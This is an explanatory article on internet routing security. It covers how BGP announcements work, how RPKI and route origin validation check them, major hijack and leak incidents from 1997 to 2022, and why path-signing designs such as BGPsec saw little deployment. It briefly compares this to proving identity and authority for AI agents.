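# Why cryptographic routing identity took decades to adopt, and what that predicts for AI agents

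## How do networks announce addresses, and what does RPKI check?

The independent networks that form the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. BGP dates from the early 1990s and has no built-in way to check these claims, so a network can announce addresses that belong to somebody else and receive traffic meant for them. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) provides part of the missing check through a certificate system in which holders of internet addresses sign statements about them. Researchers had designed a cryptographic remedy by 2000. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published a reduced form of it in 2012, but signed statements did not cover most routes until 2024. The delay is now relevant outside routing because AI agents (software systems built on AI models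 that take actions for a person or organization) raise a similar problem of how strangers can prove claims to each other.

### Networks, prefixes and paths

An autonomous system (AS) is a network under one operator's routing policy, identified by a number such as AS64500. Internet providers, universities, banks and cloud companies run them. Geoff Huston of APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counted 83,739 AS numbers in the BGP table one day in May 2025 (The ISP Column, 2025).

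Networks announce addresses in blocks called prefixes. An older-style (IPv4) address has 32 bits, and the prefix 10.20.0.0/16 is the set of all 65,536 addresses that share its first 16 bits. The prefix 10.20.5.0/24 lies inside it and holds 256 addresses. A larger number after the slash means a smaller block. On the same day in May, the table held 1,001,332 IPv4 prefixes and 221,004 in the newer IPv6 format.

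The network that holds a prefix originates it by sending its neighbours an announcement containing the prefix and its own AS number. A neighbour that adopts the route adds its own number to the front and passes the announcement on. Goldberg's *Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?* follows a Verizon Wireless prefix from AS22394 to a second Verizon network, AS6167, then to the carrier Level 3, AS3356, and on to AT&T. AT&T receives the list "3356, 6167, 22394", called the AS path. The rightmost number is the origin, and traffic travels along the path in the opposite direction to the announcement.

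Each operator sets its own routing policy, based mostly on commercial relations, and no central authority chooses routes. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to and from the rest of the internet, while peers exchange traffic without payment. The resulting rule of thumb, according to Goldberg, is that a network announces a route to a neighbour only if the neighbour is a customer or the route leads to the network's own addresses or a customer's. Otherwise it would carry traffic between two parties without being paid by either. When several routes lead to the same prefix, many operators prefer one through a customer because it brings in revenue. Path length also affects the choice.

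These preferences apply only among routes to the same prefix. A router sends each packet along the route with the longest (most specific) prefix that contains the destination. If its table holds both 10.20.0.0/16 and 10.20.5.0/24, a packet for 10.20.5.9 follows the /24, even if that route has a longer path or comes from a neighbour the operator ranks lower. A company flooded with attack traffic can legitimately use this rule by having a filtering service announce a small block inside the company's own, so that traffic for that block goes to the service.

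### Hijacks and leaks

Murphy (2006), in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, attributed the weakness to mechanisms that BGP lacks, including ones to validate an AS's authority to announce an address block and to establish that the path is authentic. Two neighbouring networks can protect the connection between their routers with a shared secret, which keeps outsiders from inserting messages. The secret doesn't prevent a neighbour from sending a false message of its own, or from repeating in good faith a false claim from three networks away.

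Operators had partial defences before RPKI. A provider can list the prefixes that each customer may announce and reject any others, but such lists are impractical for peers and for a network's own providers, which announce too many prefixes. Operators have also published their routing intentions in shared databases since the early 1990s. Huston's survey in The Internet Protocol Journal (2022) found these databases of limited use for security because they have no model of who is authorised to publish data about which addresses, and they mix stale entries with current ones.

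A hijack occurs when a network announces addresses it has no right to announce, or announces a route with a forged path, whether by mistake or on purpose. How much traffic it captures depends on the block announced. Suppose AS64500 holds 10.20.0.0/16. If AS64501 announces the same prefix, other networks choose between the two routes by their usual policies, and traffic splits. If AS64501 instead announces 10.20.5.0/24, every network that accepts the announcement sends it the traffic for that block under the most-specific-prefix rule, as happened to YouTube in 2008. The hijacker may drop the traffic, causing an outage that users notice, or may inspect it and forward it to the rightful destination without users noticing.

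*Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery et al., 2016) defines a route leak as the propagation of an announcement beyond its intended scope. The announcement itself can be entirely accurate. Typically, a company that buys service from two providers learns a route from one and, through a configuration mistake, passes it to the other. The second provider prefers customer routes, so it starts sending traffic for a distant network through the company's links, which may be far too small to carry it. Most leaks are accidents of this kind. A check on who may originate a prefix cannot catch them, because the leaked route's origin is correct.

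### From the registry to the router

Five regional internet registries allocate blocks of addresses to providers and other organizations, and a provider may pass parts of its block to customers. *An Infrastructure to Support Secure Internet Routing* (Lepinski and Kent, 2012) sets out the design of RPKI, in which a chain of certificates mirrors this chain of allocations. Each registry publishes a root certificate, or trust anchor, from which checking starts, so in practice there are five hierarchies.

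Below the root, the registry issues each holder a resource certificate, which ties a public key to a list of address blocks. Whoever controls the matching private key can sign statements about those blocks. The certificate does not reveal who the holder is, since its name field contains an arbitrary label. Lepinski and Kent describe the system as providing authorization without authentication. They designed it this way so that registries could avoid the cost and legal liability of verifying names.

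The holder then signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). The current standard, *A Profile for Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs)* (Snijders, 2024), specifies that a ROA contains one AS number, one or more prefixes and, optionally, a maximum length for each prefix. The maximum length sets the smallest block within the prefix that the AS may announce. Without it, the AS may announce only the exact prefix. A holder that wants two networks to announce the same block signs two ROAs. The AS named in a ROA signs nothing. Holders can create ROAs on the registry's system or run their own signing service and repository, which gives them more control but takes more work.

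A network that wants to check announcements installs validator software. The validator downloads the certificates and ROAs from every repository. It follows the signatures from each ROA back to a registry root, confirms that the signer's certificate includes the prefixes in the ROA, and discards whatever has expired or been revoked. The network doesn't need to trust the repositories, because the signatures reveal altered files and signed inventories reveal missing ones. Many operators repeat this process every ten minutes, according to APNIC Labs, the research arm of the registry APNIC. The validator outputs a list of records, each with a prefix, an AS number and a maximum length.

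The router receives this list and performs no cryptography. Router manufacturers had insisted that BGP stay unchanged, and the arrangement also spared operators significant hardware upgrades. But it leaves the router unable to detect a corrupted list. *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Bush, 2014) therefore advises operators to place the validated data close to their routers and protect the connection.

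Route origin validation (ROV) compares announcements with the list. *BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) defines it with two relations. A record has a prefix P, an AS number A and a maximum length m. An announcement has a prefix p of length n and an origin AS o.

- The record *covers* the announcement if p equals P or lies inside it.
- The record *matches* the announcement if it covers it, n ≤ m, and o = A.

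The announcement is valid if at least one record matches it. It is invalid if at least one record covers it and none matches. If no record covers it, the result is "not found". Under the standard, routers must not exclude a route based on these results unless the operator has configured them to do so.

### One ROA and four announcements

Let the holder of 10.20.0.0/16 sign a ROA for AS64500 with maximum length 16.

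| Announcement | Covered? | Length 16 or less? | Origin AS64500? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/16 from AS64500 | yes | yes | yes | valid |
| 10.20.5.0/24 from AS64501 | yes | no | no | invalid |
| 10.20.5.0/24 from AS64500 | yes | no | yes | invalid |
| 10.30.0.0/16 from any AS | no | – | – | not found |

The /24 from AS64501 is the dangerous hijack described above, and a network has to drop it. Bush points out that giving it a low preference would not help, because the router would still forward packets along the most specific prefix. But the same announcement could come from an honest customer to whom the holder had assigned that /24. If the customer has no ROA, the holder's ROA for the large block makes the customer's route invalid. Bush therefore requires holders to make sure that such customers have ROAs before signing one for the whole block. An invalid result means that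 the route conflicts with the records, which may be due to an attack or to missing or incorrect records.

Rejecting a /24 even when it comes from AS64500 guards against forged routes, because nobody has verified the AS path. AS64501 can announce 10.20.5.0/24 with the invented path "64501, 64500", as if the two were neighbours. With a maximum length of 24, that route would be valid, and if AS64500 announces only the /16, the forged route would be the only one to the /24 and would attract all its traffic. With a maximum length of 16, the forger can only imitate the /16, where its route competes with the genuine one and is one step longer. *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends that holders authorize only the prefixes they announce. It cites measurements from June 2017 in which 12% of the prefixes in ROAs had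 a maximum length longer than the prefix, and 84% of those were open to this attack. The strict setting can delay urgent changes, however. If AS64500 later needs to announce a /24 quickly, the holder must first sign a new ROA, and ROAs spread more slowly than BGP announcements.

The forged /16 remains valid in either case. Stopping it would require path validation, which checks the whole chain of networks. Mohapatra and colleagues saw origin validation as protection against misconfiguration more than against a determined attacker.

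### Why networks accept unsigned routes

The router has no information about 10.30.0.0/16. The announcement may be a hijack, or the holder may never have signed anything. Huston and Michaelson explained in an early IETF document that nobody can reliably call such a route invalid while only some holders sign. Networks that check therefore normally accept valid and not-found routes and drop invalid ones.

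Refusing every route without a ROA would be drastic even now. On 30 October 2025, NSRC's *IPv4 R&E Routing Table Report* (2025), compiled from the view of the Australian academic network AARNet, listed 1,013,936 IPv4 routes. Of these, 584,665 had a valid ROA, 130 were invalid and 429,141 had no ROA. A network that refused the last group would have discarded 42% of the table. Valid routes to larger blocks could not have replaced the discarded ones, because a ROA for a larger block also covers every smaller block inside it, so the smaller routes would not have been counted as having no ROA. The network's own customers would have suffered first, while the holders who had not signed would have remained reachable from everywhere else.

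Accepting unsigned routes also helps the system tolerate failures. If a repository goes offline, validators keep using the data they have downloaded until it expires, and after that the affected routes generally change from valid to not found, as APNIC Labs notes. Traffic still flows, but without protection. If networks rejected unsigned routes, the same fault would disconnect networks.

Bush suggested in 2014 that operators rank valid routes above unsigned ones, which RPKI classes as "not found". NLNOG's *Rejecting RPKI Invalid BGP Routes*, a guide from the Dutch network operators' group, now advises them to reject invalid routes and leave the ranking alone. A 2026 draft, IETF's *Guidance to Avoid Carrying RPKI Validation States in BGP Path Attributes*, warns that labelling routes with their validation results can set off waves of needless BGP updates whenever somebody issues or revokes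 a ROA. The ranking would have made little difference anyway, because whether a record covers a prefix does not depend on who announces it. A router with one consistent list of records therefore never classes one route to a prefix as valid and another route to the same prefix as not found. Signing benefits the holder because other networks may drop a rival route, not because they prefer the holder's own.

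That benefit depends on other organizations, because address holders sign and the networks that receive announcements check. An organization can do either without the other. The holder of 10.20.0.0/16 can sign a correct ROA and still lose traffic to AS64501 if the networks in between do not check. A network that checks every announcement gains nothing for prefixes whose holders have not signed. Signing and checking can also advance at different speeds. Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024) report in *RPKI* that more than 50% of announced prefixes have ROAs and about 25% of networks enforce ROV.

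An organization that receives a request from an AI agent has a similar problem in establishing who runs the agent and what the agent may do. The agent may state that a certain company runs it and that a certain customer has allowed it to spend up to 200 dollars on a train ticket, but an ordinary web request proves neither claim. RPKI covers only permission and does not name the holder, which is enough for a router deciding whether to drop a route. A merchant will often need to know both whether the customer agreed to the purchase and whom to hold responsible if it goes wrong. The recipient will also have to check any signature the agent carries.

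## What did three decades of routing incidents show, and who bore the cost?

Large routing failures began long before anyone could sign a ROA. Seven incidents between 1997 and 2022 left enough routing data or first-hand testimony to identify which network made the error, which networks passed it on and who was harmed. The last column of the table assumes that the address holders had signed ROAs permitting only the block sizes they announced, and that the networks that passed the routes on had instead dropped invalid ones. At the time, at least one of these conditions was usually not met.

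| Incident | Duration | Who erred or attacked | Who passed it on | Who lost | Would origin validation have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS7007, 25 April 1997 | 45 minutes until the network unplugged itself; traces for over 7 hours | MAI Network Services, after a customer's error | Sprint, UUNET, MCI | Networks across the internet, including MAI | Yes |
| YouTube, 24 February 2008 | 2 hours 14 minutes | Pakistan Telecom | PCCW | YouTube and its users | Yes |
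| China Telecom, 8 April 2010 | 18 minutes | China Telecom | Neighbours including AT&T and NTT | Holders of at least 37,000 prefixes, with little visible damage | Yes |
| MyEtherWallet, 24 April 2018 | About 2 hours | eNet or one of its customers | Hurricane Electric and three others | Wallet users, about $150,000 | Yes |
| Safe Host, 6 June 2019 | Over 2 hours | Safe Host | China Telecom | European mobile networks | Only for blocks smaller than the ROAs allowed |
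| Verizon, 24 June 2019 | 2 hours 4 minutes | DQE and its customer Allegheny | Verizon | Cloudflare, Amazon and others | Yes, for the blocks that DQE's software had split |
| KlaySwap, 3 February 2022 | Up to 3 hours | Unknown attackers | Zayo | Exchange users, about $2 million | Yes |

### Accidents

In April 1997 a customer of MAI, a US provider, sent MAI's router about 23,000 routes, and MAI had no filter to reject them. Bono (1997) wrote in *7007 Explanation and Apology* that the router then split their address blocks into smaller ones and erased their paths, which MAI's engineers could not yet explain. More than 73,000 routes went out with AS7007 as their apparent origin, and routers elsewhere followed them because they were more specific. MAI shut down its session with Sprint after 15 minutes and unplugged all its equipment after 45. Two hours later Sprint's technicians still could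 not clear the routes from their tables. Freedman (1997), writing from another provider, described in *7007* how the routes kept returning after being deleted because Sprint, UUNET and MCI all carried them. Misel (1997), whose own routes had appeared under MAI's number, wrote in *Wow, AS7007!* the same day that filters at the backbone providers should have prevented the incident.

Pakistani authorities had demanded a block on YouTube, so Pakistan Telecom announced a false route for a /24 inside YouTube's /22 to attract the traffic and discard it. The company meant the route to stay inside Pakistan, but its provider PCCW accepted it and announced it to the rest of the internet. *Pakistan Telecom Hijacks YouTube* (Brown and Zmijewski, 2008) reports that 97 networks were carrying the route within two minutes of its first appearance.

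YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. According to *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, YouTube first announced the same /24 as Pakistan Telecom, but this won back only part of the traffic. It then announced two /25s, which far fewer networks picked up. The hijack ended when PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes. A strict ROA for the /22 would have made both the false /24 and YouTube's own emergency routes invalid.

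China Telecom's 2010 error involved far more routes but did less visible harm. One of its data centres originated prefixes belonging to networks around the world. Toonk (2010), in *Chinese BGP hijack, putting things into perspective*, counted about 37,000 of them, or 11% of the routing table, while Gill (2012), in *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies*, put the number at 50,000. They included prefixes of the US Senate and the Department of Defense, and a commission reported the incident to Congress. The press then reported that China had diverted 15% of internet traffic. Toonk objected that a count of prefixes does not measure traffic, and Craig Labovitz of the security firm Arbor Networks told eWEEK that the 15% figure was wrong.

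The data suggest an accident. Toonk found about as many Chinese networks affected as American ones, although the US had ten times as many registered prefixes. Gill found that outside China fewer than 1% of the false routes were more specific than existing ones, even though more specific routes capture the most traffic, but held that routing data alone cannot prove intent. Unusually, some traffic still reached its destination after passing through China Telecom. China Telecom could forward it through neighbouring networks that had kept their genuine routes, often because those routes ran through their own paying customers. Users would have noticed a slower connection at most.

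The two accidents of June 2019 were route leaks, which an origin check normally misses. APNIC's *Large European routing leak sends traffic through China Telecom* (2019) describes how the Swiss data centre company Safe Host leaked over 70,000 routes to China Telecom in Frankfurt. China Telecom then announced them to other networks and drew in traffic meant for Swisscom, KPN and other large European carriers.

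The Verizon leak later that month also involved invented routes. DQE, a provider in Pennsylvania, used software that splits other networks' address blocks into smaller ones to steer its own outgoing traffic. DQE sent the invented routes to its customer Allegheny, which passed them to its other provider, Verizon, and Verizon announced them to the rest of the internet. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point, according to its *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*.

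The splitting made many of the leaked routes detectable. *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts* (Levy, 2019) lists 13 routes to /21 blocks for which Cloudflare's ROAs allowed nothing smaller than a /20, so the routes were invalid even though they named Cloudflare as the origin. AT&T had begun dropping invalid routes from its peers by February 2019, and its traffic with Cloudflare showed no disturbance. Levy calls this a clear win for RPKI, but the evidence is weaker than that because AT&T also rejected any route from one of the largest carriers if another of them appeared further down the path. Telia and NTT used the same filter, and neither appeared among the networks that had accepted the leak from Verizon.

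### Thefts

In April 2018, attackers hijacked traffic to Amazon's domain name service, which translates the names of its customers' websites into addresses. eNet, a provider in Columbus, Ohio, announced five /24 address blocks containing Amazon's servers, possibly on behalf of a customer. Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* (2018) explains that the impostor servers answered only for myetherwallet.com, a site for managing the cryptocurrency Ether, and sent its visitors to a copy hosted in Russia. Queries for Amazon's other customers failed. The copy had no valid security certificate, so victims had to click through a browser warning before the attackers could take their login details. Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018) puts the loss at $150,000.

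Some of eNet's neighbours blocked the false routes without any cryptography. *What Happened?* (Siddiqui, 2018) reports that Level 3, Cogent and NTT had prefix filters in place, while Hurricane Electric, 1&1, Shaw and BroadbandOne passed the routes on. Only about 15% of the monitoring company Dyn's measurement points received them.

In 2022, attackers stole from customers of KlaySwap, a Korean cryptocurrency exchange, without triggering a browser warning. Customers' browsers loaded one of KlaySwap's scripts from servers belonging to another company, Kakao. The attackers hijacked the addresses of those servers and then applied for a certificate in the name of Kakao's site. A certificate authority checks such a request by connecting to the site, but this connection also went to the attackers, so they obtained a certificate that browsers accepted. *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's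 security to steal $2 million*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, describes how the altered script redirected customers' transfers. The customers lost about $2 million, and the attackers kept roughly half of that after fees and exchange losses.

The false routes named AS9457 as their origin. That network belongs to Dreamline, the hosting company that held the addresses and had assigned them to Kakao. *Cryptocurrency attack due to BGP hijacking* (Wesie, 2022) found no sign that Dreamline had any connection to Zayo, the carrier through which the routes appeared, and concluded that somebody behind Zayo was probably impersonating Dreamline. No ROA existed for the blocks. Internet Society's *KlaySwap* (2022) suggests a ROA naming Kakao's networks with a maximum length of 24. This would have made the attackers' routes invalid as announced, but the attackers could have forged Kakao's number as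 easily as Dreamline's. As an alternative, *KlaySwap* suggests a ROA limited to the larger blocks that Kakao really announced, which closes this gap.

### Who could have stopped them

Goldberg calls the incentives for filtering lopsided. PCCW could have prevented the YouTube hijack by keeping a list of the prefixes that Pakistan Telecom was entitled to announce. The same list on the routers of YouTube or any other victim would not have helped. Similarly, Hurricane Electric could have filtered to protect MyEtherWallet's users, and Verizon could have filtered to protect Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare, a cap on the number of routes Verizon accepted from Allegheny would have stopped the 2019 leak at no cost to Verizon. Eight hours after the incident, Cloudflare's engineers had still not heard from Verizon.

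A carrier that lets an error through can also be harmed by it, although the harm is small compared with what everyone else suffers. Freedman reported that a Sprint router failed under the load of some 72,000 routes from AS7007, and Levy's traffic data show that Verizon's own subscribers lost part of their access to Cloudflare in 2019. Checking origins also protects a network's own customers from false routes, and does so much better than a list of its customers' prefixes.

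Victims can help protect themselves by signing a Route Origin Authorization (ROA) for their prefixes. The carrier Telia was already dropping invalid routes during one hijack, but an operator in the mailing-list thread *BGP route hijack by AS10990* pointed out that this did not protect prefixes without a ROA.

The KlaySwap theft is the clearest case of a loss falling on a company that did not control the routing. KlaySwap compensated its customers, but it did not hold the hijacked addresses and could not have signed for them. Dreamline held them, Kakao used them, and Zayo let the false routes through. KlaySwap's only defence, which did not involve routing, was to stop loading code from another company's server. Birge-Lee conceded this to a critic, but added that the attackers could then have hijacked KlaySwap's own site.

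### Did incidents lead to adoption?

The dates offer little evidence that famous incidents made holders sign. Work on RPKI at the IETF began two years before the YouTube hijack, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026), and the registries began issuing certificates in 2011. In 2014, six years after YouTube's outage and four after China Telecom's error, Goldberg wrote that ROAs existed for about 4% of announced routes. In *Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption*, Testart, Wolff and colleagues (2024) found that coverage of IPv4 prefixes rose from 12% in January 2019 to 52% in August 2024. That rise followed the thefts and leaks of 2018 and 2019, but much else changed in those years.

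China is the clearest case against a direct link between incidents and adoption. IPinfo found that the share of Chinese IPv4 addresses in valid routes rose from 3.7% in September 2025 to 83.0% a year later. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* traces the jump to the national registry, which began publishing ROAs in bulk in April 2026, 16 years after the China Telecom incident. Kentik knows of no major leak involving a Chinese carrier since late 2020, so a recent leak doesn't explain the timing.

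Individual companies did react. MAI put filters on all its neighbours within a day. China Telecom joined MANRS, a voluntary code of routing practice, in late 2020, after the Safe Host leak and several earlier ones. Cloudflare signed ROAs for some of its blocks in August 2018, a little over three months after the MyEtherWallet hijack had fed false answers to its own name service in Chicago, Sydney and other cities. The timing suggests that the hijack prompted Cloudflare to sign, but doesn't prove it. AT&T decided to drop invalid routes four months before the Verizon leak, so it cannot have been responding to that leak.

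*Stop, DROP, and ROA* (Oliver, Akiwate et al., 2022) tested the link on a larger scale, using a blocklist of address blocks used by hijackers, spammers or other criminals. The anti-spam organization Spamhaus keeps the list. Of 186 unsigned prefixes that Spamhaus added and later removed, 42.5% gained a ROA between June 2019 and March 2022. The figure was 22.3% for prefixes that were never on the list and 13.8% for those that stayed on it. To have a prefix removed, its holder must show Spamhaus that the problem will not recur, which gives the holder a reason to sign.

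Oliver and colleagues say that their data cannot prove causation. A holder attentive enough to get a block off the list may have signed it anyway, and the low signing rate among neglected blocks is consistent with this. Spammers had also held some of the listed blocks from the start, so a block's removal did not always mean that a hijacked owner had recovered it. Even if the abuse caused the whole difference, more than half of the removed prefixes remained unsigned.

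Operators' answers also suggest that being hijacked often doesn't lead them to deploy RPKI. APNIC's *Worldwide survey engages network operators on BGP hijacking* (2018) summarises the replies of 75 operators. Of these, 40% had been hijacked, mostly for an hour or more, and 71% had not deployed RPKI, so at least 11% had been hijacked and still had not deployed it. According to *A Survey among Network Operators on BGP Prefix Hijacking* (2018), their main reasons for not deploying it were that few others used RPKI and that it therefore offered little security. They also cited cost and complexity. Many relied on route filters, and some connected directly to as many networks as possible, which limits how far a false route can draw traffic away.

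That choice was defensible for a single company. Most of the incidents in the table ended within about two hours, after engineers had telephoned each other or withdrawn routes by hand. Most were accidents, and any given network could expect to go years without an incident. But *Quantifying the Proportion of Hijacked Prefixes* cites a hijack and leak that cut more than 300 networks in 70 countries off from Cloudflare's public name service for about eight hours.

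The repairs did not prevent similar incidents. LACNIC's *A Brief History of the Internet’s Biggest BGP Incidents* recounts how carriers in Myanmar in 2021 and in Russia in 2022 tried to block Twitter with false routes that escaped abroad, as Pakistan Telecom's had in 2008. Overall, routing incidents seem to have prompted some of the firms closest to them to act and given arguments to people who already wanted RPKI, but they do not explain when most address holders signed.

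### How many incidents are there?

Recent hijack counts differ by a factor of thousands because they measure different things. *BGP Hijack Monitor*, a public tracker, had recorded 38,738 events, counting a hijack whenever a route's origin conflicts with every ROA covering it. This method counts a legitimate customer's route as a hijack if the provider forgot to sign a ROA for it. It also counts routes that almost no networks receive. In September 2026, IPinfo found that 71% of routes with the wrong origin reached only one of the hundreds of routers that feed public measurement projects.

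*Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) applied a stricter test and counted 220 hijack events after excluding one especially active network and some recurring anomalies. The researchers wrote to 194 suspected perpetrators and 194 suspected victims. Ten replies confirmed an event, and the causes identified included technical errors and changes of ownership.

In the third quarter of 2026, the security company Curator recorded 11 global route leaks and one global hijack, and called the number abnormally high, according to CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026). Yet the number of networks that originated hijacks of any reach that quarter was 38.2% lower than a year earlier. Curator attributes the decline to the spread of ROAs, which would also be consistent with leaks outnumbering hijacks among the global incidents. But a count of hijacking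 networks does not measure damage, and in the same quarter Curator recorded a deliberate hijack that passed the ROA check.

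## Why were designs that sign the whole path not deployed?

A hijacker can pass a ROA check by forging a path that ends in the authorized network. Before RPKI existed, engineers had designed a defense against this that required every network along a route to sign the announcement, so the receiver could check the whole path. The IETF published a version of this design, BGPsec, as a standard in 2017. As of 2026, BGPsec has no known production use on the public internet.

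### From Secure BGP to BGPsec

The first full design was Secure BGP (S-BGP), which Stephen Kent, Charles Lynn, Karen Seo and a colleague developed at the research company BBN Technologies. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the work, according to Kent's *Securing the Border Gateway Protocol*. The draft *Secure BGP* (Lynn, Mikkelson and Seo, 1999) set out how routers should process S-BGP's signed statements. An address attestation authorized an AS to originate a prefix, as a ROA does now. Route attestations covered the path, and every AS that passed the route on added one. Kent, Lynn and colleagues already saw in *Secure Border Gateway Protocol (S-BGP)* (2000) that widespread adoption would depend on avoiding excessive processing, bandwidth and storage overhead.

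The router manufacturer Cisco promoted a rival design, secure origin BGP (soBGP). Cisco's *soBGP* (2003), a presentation to North American operators, proposed that networks vouch for each other in a web of trust with no single root. Networks would also publish signed information about their connections, which together would form a map of the internet, so a receiver could check that every link in an announced path existed. This test is weaker than S-BGP's, because every link in a path can be real even if no announcement ever travelled along it. But operators could move the cryptography off their routers, and Cisco promised some security wherever more than one network took part.

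Neither design was widely adopted. Wan, Kranakis and van Oorschot (2005) called them the two leading proposals and offered a compromise, with central control of AS numbers and a decentralized check on who may originate a prefix. In June 2006, White was still revising Cisco's design in *Architecture and Deployment Considerations for Secure Origin BGP (soBGP)*. Suchara, Avramopoulos and Rexford (2007) noted that no secure variant of BGP was in wide use. They modelled an ideal protocol that detected every malicious route and found that, under partial deployment, just avoiding those routes gave good security only in limited scenarios.

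By then the IETF had a new working group, Secure Inter-Domain Routing. Huston and Bush describe how it divided the problem into three stages: signed statements about addresses, then checks on the origin of a route, then protection of the path. The first stage produced the RPKI architecture of 2012, which Kent co-wrote, and the second produced the rules for origin validation a year later. Work on the third was under way by March 2011, when Lepinski published an early draft, *BGPSEC Protocol Specification* (Lepinski, 2011). The final standard, *BGPsec Protocol Specification* (Lepinski and Sriram, 2017), came 17 years after the S-BGP paper.

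### How BGPsec signs a path

BGPsec uses RPKI certificates to tie a router's public key to its network's AS number. Suppose AS64500 originates 10.20.0.0/16 and the route passes through AS64502, AS64503 and AS64504 to AS64505.

1. AS64500 signs the prefix, its own number and the number of the next network, AS64502.
2. AS64502 adds its number and signs everything so far, including the first signature, together with the number of AS64503.
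3. AS64503 does the same and names AS64504.
4. AS64504 does the same and names AS64505.

In general, the Nth network on the path computes

s(N) = Sign[ AS(N+1), s(N−1), AS(N), …, s(1), AS(2), AS(1), prefix ]

with its own private key, where s(N) is its signature and AS(N+1) is the network to which it is sending the route. AS64505 receives four signatures and checks them from the newest to the oldest. The newest must name AS64505 itself, and each older one must name the network that signed after it. If any signature fails, the path is not valid.

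Naming the next network in each signature prevents forgery. To announce the path "64501, 64500", the hijacker AS64501 would need a signature from AS64500 that names AS64501. AS64500 has never made one, because the two are not neighbours. For the same reason, AS64504 cannot cut AS64502 and AS64503 out of the path to make its route look shorter.

The guarantee has limits. Lepinski and Sriram point out that valid signatures show the path the announcement took, but traffic may take a different one. Two colluding networks that are not neighbours can also send each other signed announcements through a tunnel. A leaked route can still have a complete set of valid signatures, because the network that leaked it chose to pass it on.

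### One network that does not take part

Now suppose AS64503 has not adopted BGPsec. AS64502 must remove the signatures and send AS64503 an ordinary BGP message. AS64503 forwards that message to AS64504, which has adopted BGPsec but is not allowed to start signing a route that arrived unsigned.

| Network | Signatures received if all five take part | Signatures received if AS64503 does not |
|---|---|---|
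| AS64502 | 1 | 1 |
| AS64503 | 2 | 0 |
| AS64504 | 3 | 0 |
| AS64505 | 4 | 0 |

Four of the five networks have deployed BGPsec, but only AS64502 can verify anything, and it can verify only that its direct neighbour sent the route. If a random half of all networks adopted BGPsec, about 3% of five-network paths would be signed from end to end. Adopters would probably cluster instead, and Lepinski and Sriram expected them to form groups of adjoining networks that would slowly merge. Until the groups merged, each could protect only routes that began and stayed inside it.

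The working group considered letting AS64504 sign anyway. White's rival design allowed such gaps, but *BGPsec Design Choices and Summary of Supporting Discussions* (Sriram, 2018) explains why BGPsec does not. If networks preferred partly signed routes to unsigned ones, a faulty or hostile adopter could invent an unsigned route with a legitimate origin, then add its own signature to make other networks more likely to choose it.

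Origin validation does not have this weakness, because the network checking an announcement receives the ROA separately. A participant on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American network operators' group, pointed out in November 2023 that an announcement loses its BGPsec protection when it leaves a group of adopters, but the next network that checks ROAs can still verify its origin.

### The costs

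A router that performs origin validation compares announcements with a list, whereas a BGPsec router has to sign and verify messages as they arrive, which Goldberg expected might require hardware accelerators. BGPsec would also increase the number of messages. Sriram reports that an ordinary BGP message announces about four prefixes on average, but a BGPsec message may contain only one, because a network that passed on only some of the prefixes could not produce valid signatures for them. Each signature also names its recipient, so a router with 50 neighbouring networks has to sign the same route 50 times.

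The load is worst when a connection fails and recovers, because the router must then resend its whole table. At the table's size in 2025, that could require a million signatures for IPv4 alone, unless the router had stored the old ones. The designers therefore allowed overloaded routers to suspend signing and checking temporarily. But because an honest neighbour may send unsigned routes, a receiver can't treat missing signatures as evidence of an attack. The designers decided not to try to prevent downgrades to unsigned routes.

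Signing the whole path also makes messages larger. Each network adds about 90 bytes to the path, made up of a 64-byte signature, its key identifier and other fields, compared with four bytes for an AS number alone. An average path of 3.8 networks would need about 350 bytes. BGP limited messages to 4,096 bytes, and the designers wanted 64 kilobytes so that long paths could hold two sets of signatures during a change of algorithm. They expected such a change to take two to four years, and routers would need enough memory and processing power to handle both sets throughout.

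BGPsec also requires every signing router to hold a private key, whereas origin validation requires none on routers. The design allows each router to have its own key pair, so that an operator can revoke a compromised router's key without disrupting the others. Somebody has to issue, renew and replace all the certificates for these keys.

The designers found a cheaper option for stubs, which are networks without customers. A stub may sign the routes it originates but receive ordinary unsigned BGP, so it does not need a hardware upgrade. This would have helped the roughly 85% of networks that are stubs, but not the carriers, which pass on other networks' routes and would have had to do most of the cryptography.

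### What would partial deployment have gained?

*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) tested whether path signing would be worth these costs while only some networks used it. The study assumed that ROAs and origin validation were already in place everywhere, so its simulated attacker pretended to have a direct connection to the victim rather than to be the origin. The attacker announced the path "attacker, victim" to all its neighbours in unsigned BGP.

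The simulation ran on a map of the internet from September 2012 with 39,056 networks, 73,442 links between customers and providers, and 62,129 links between peers. Let V be the set of all networks and S the set that has adopted path signing. For an attacker m and a victim d, the researchers counted the networks that still chose a genuine route to d. Their measure of security is

H(S) = average over all pairs (m, d) of [ networks with a genuine route to d ] / ( |V| − 2 )

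where subtracting 2 leaves out the attacker and the victim. With nobody signing paths, H was at least 60%. Origin validation alone thus defeats much of an attack it was never meant to stop, because the extra step in the forged path leads many networks to choose the shorter genuine one.

How much signing adds to this depends on what an operator does when a signed route is expensive or long and an unsigned one is cheap or short. Lychev and colleagues modelled three policies:

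- **Security first:** the operator takes a signed route whatever it costs.
- **Security second:** the operator prefers routes through customers, then peers, then providers. Among routes of the same type it takes a signed one, even if it is longer.
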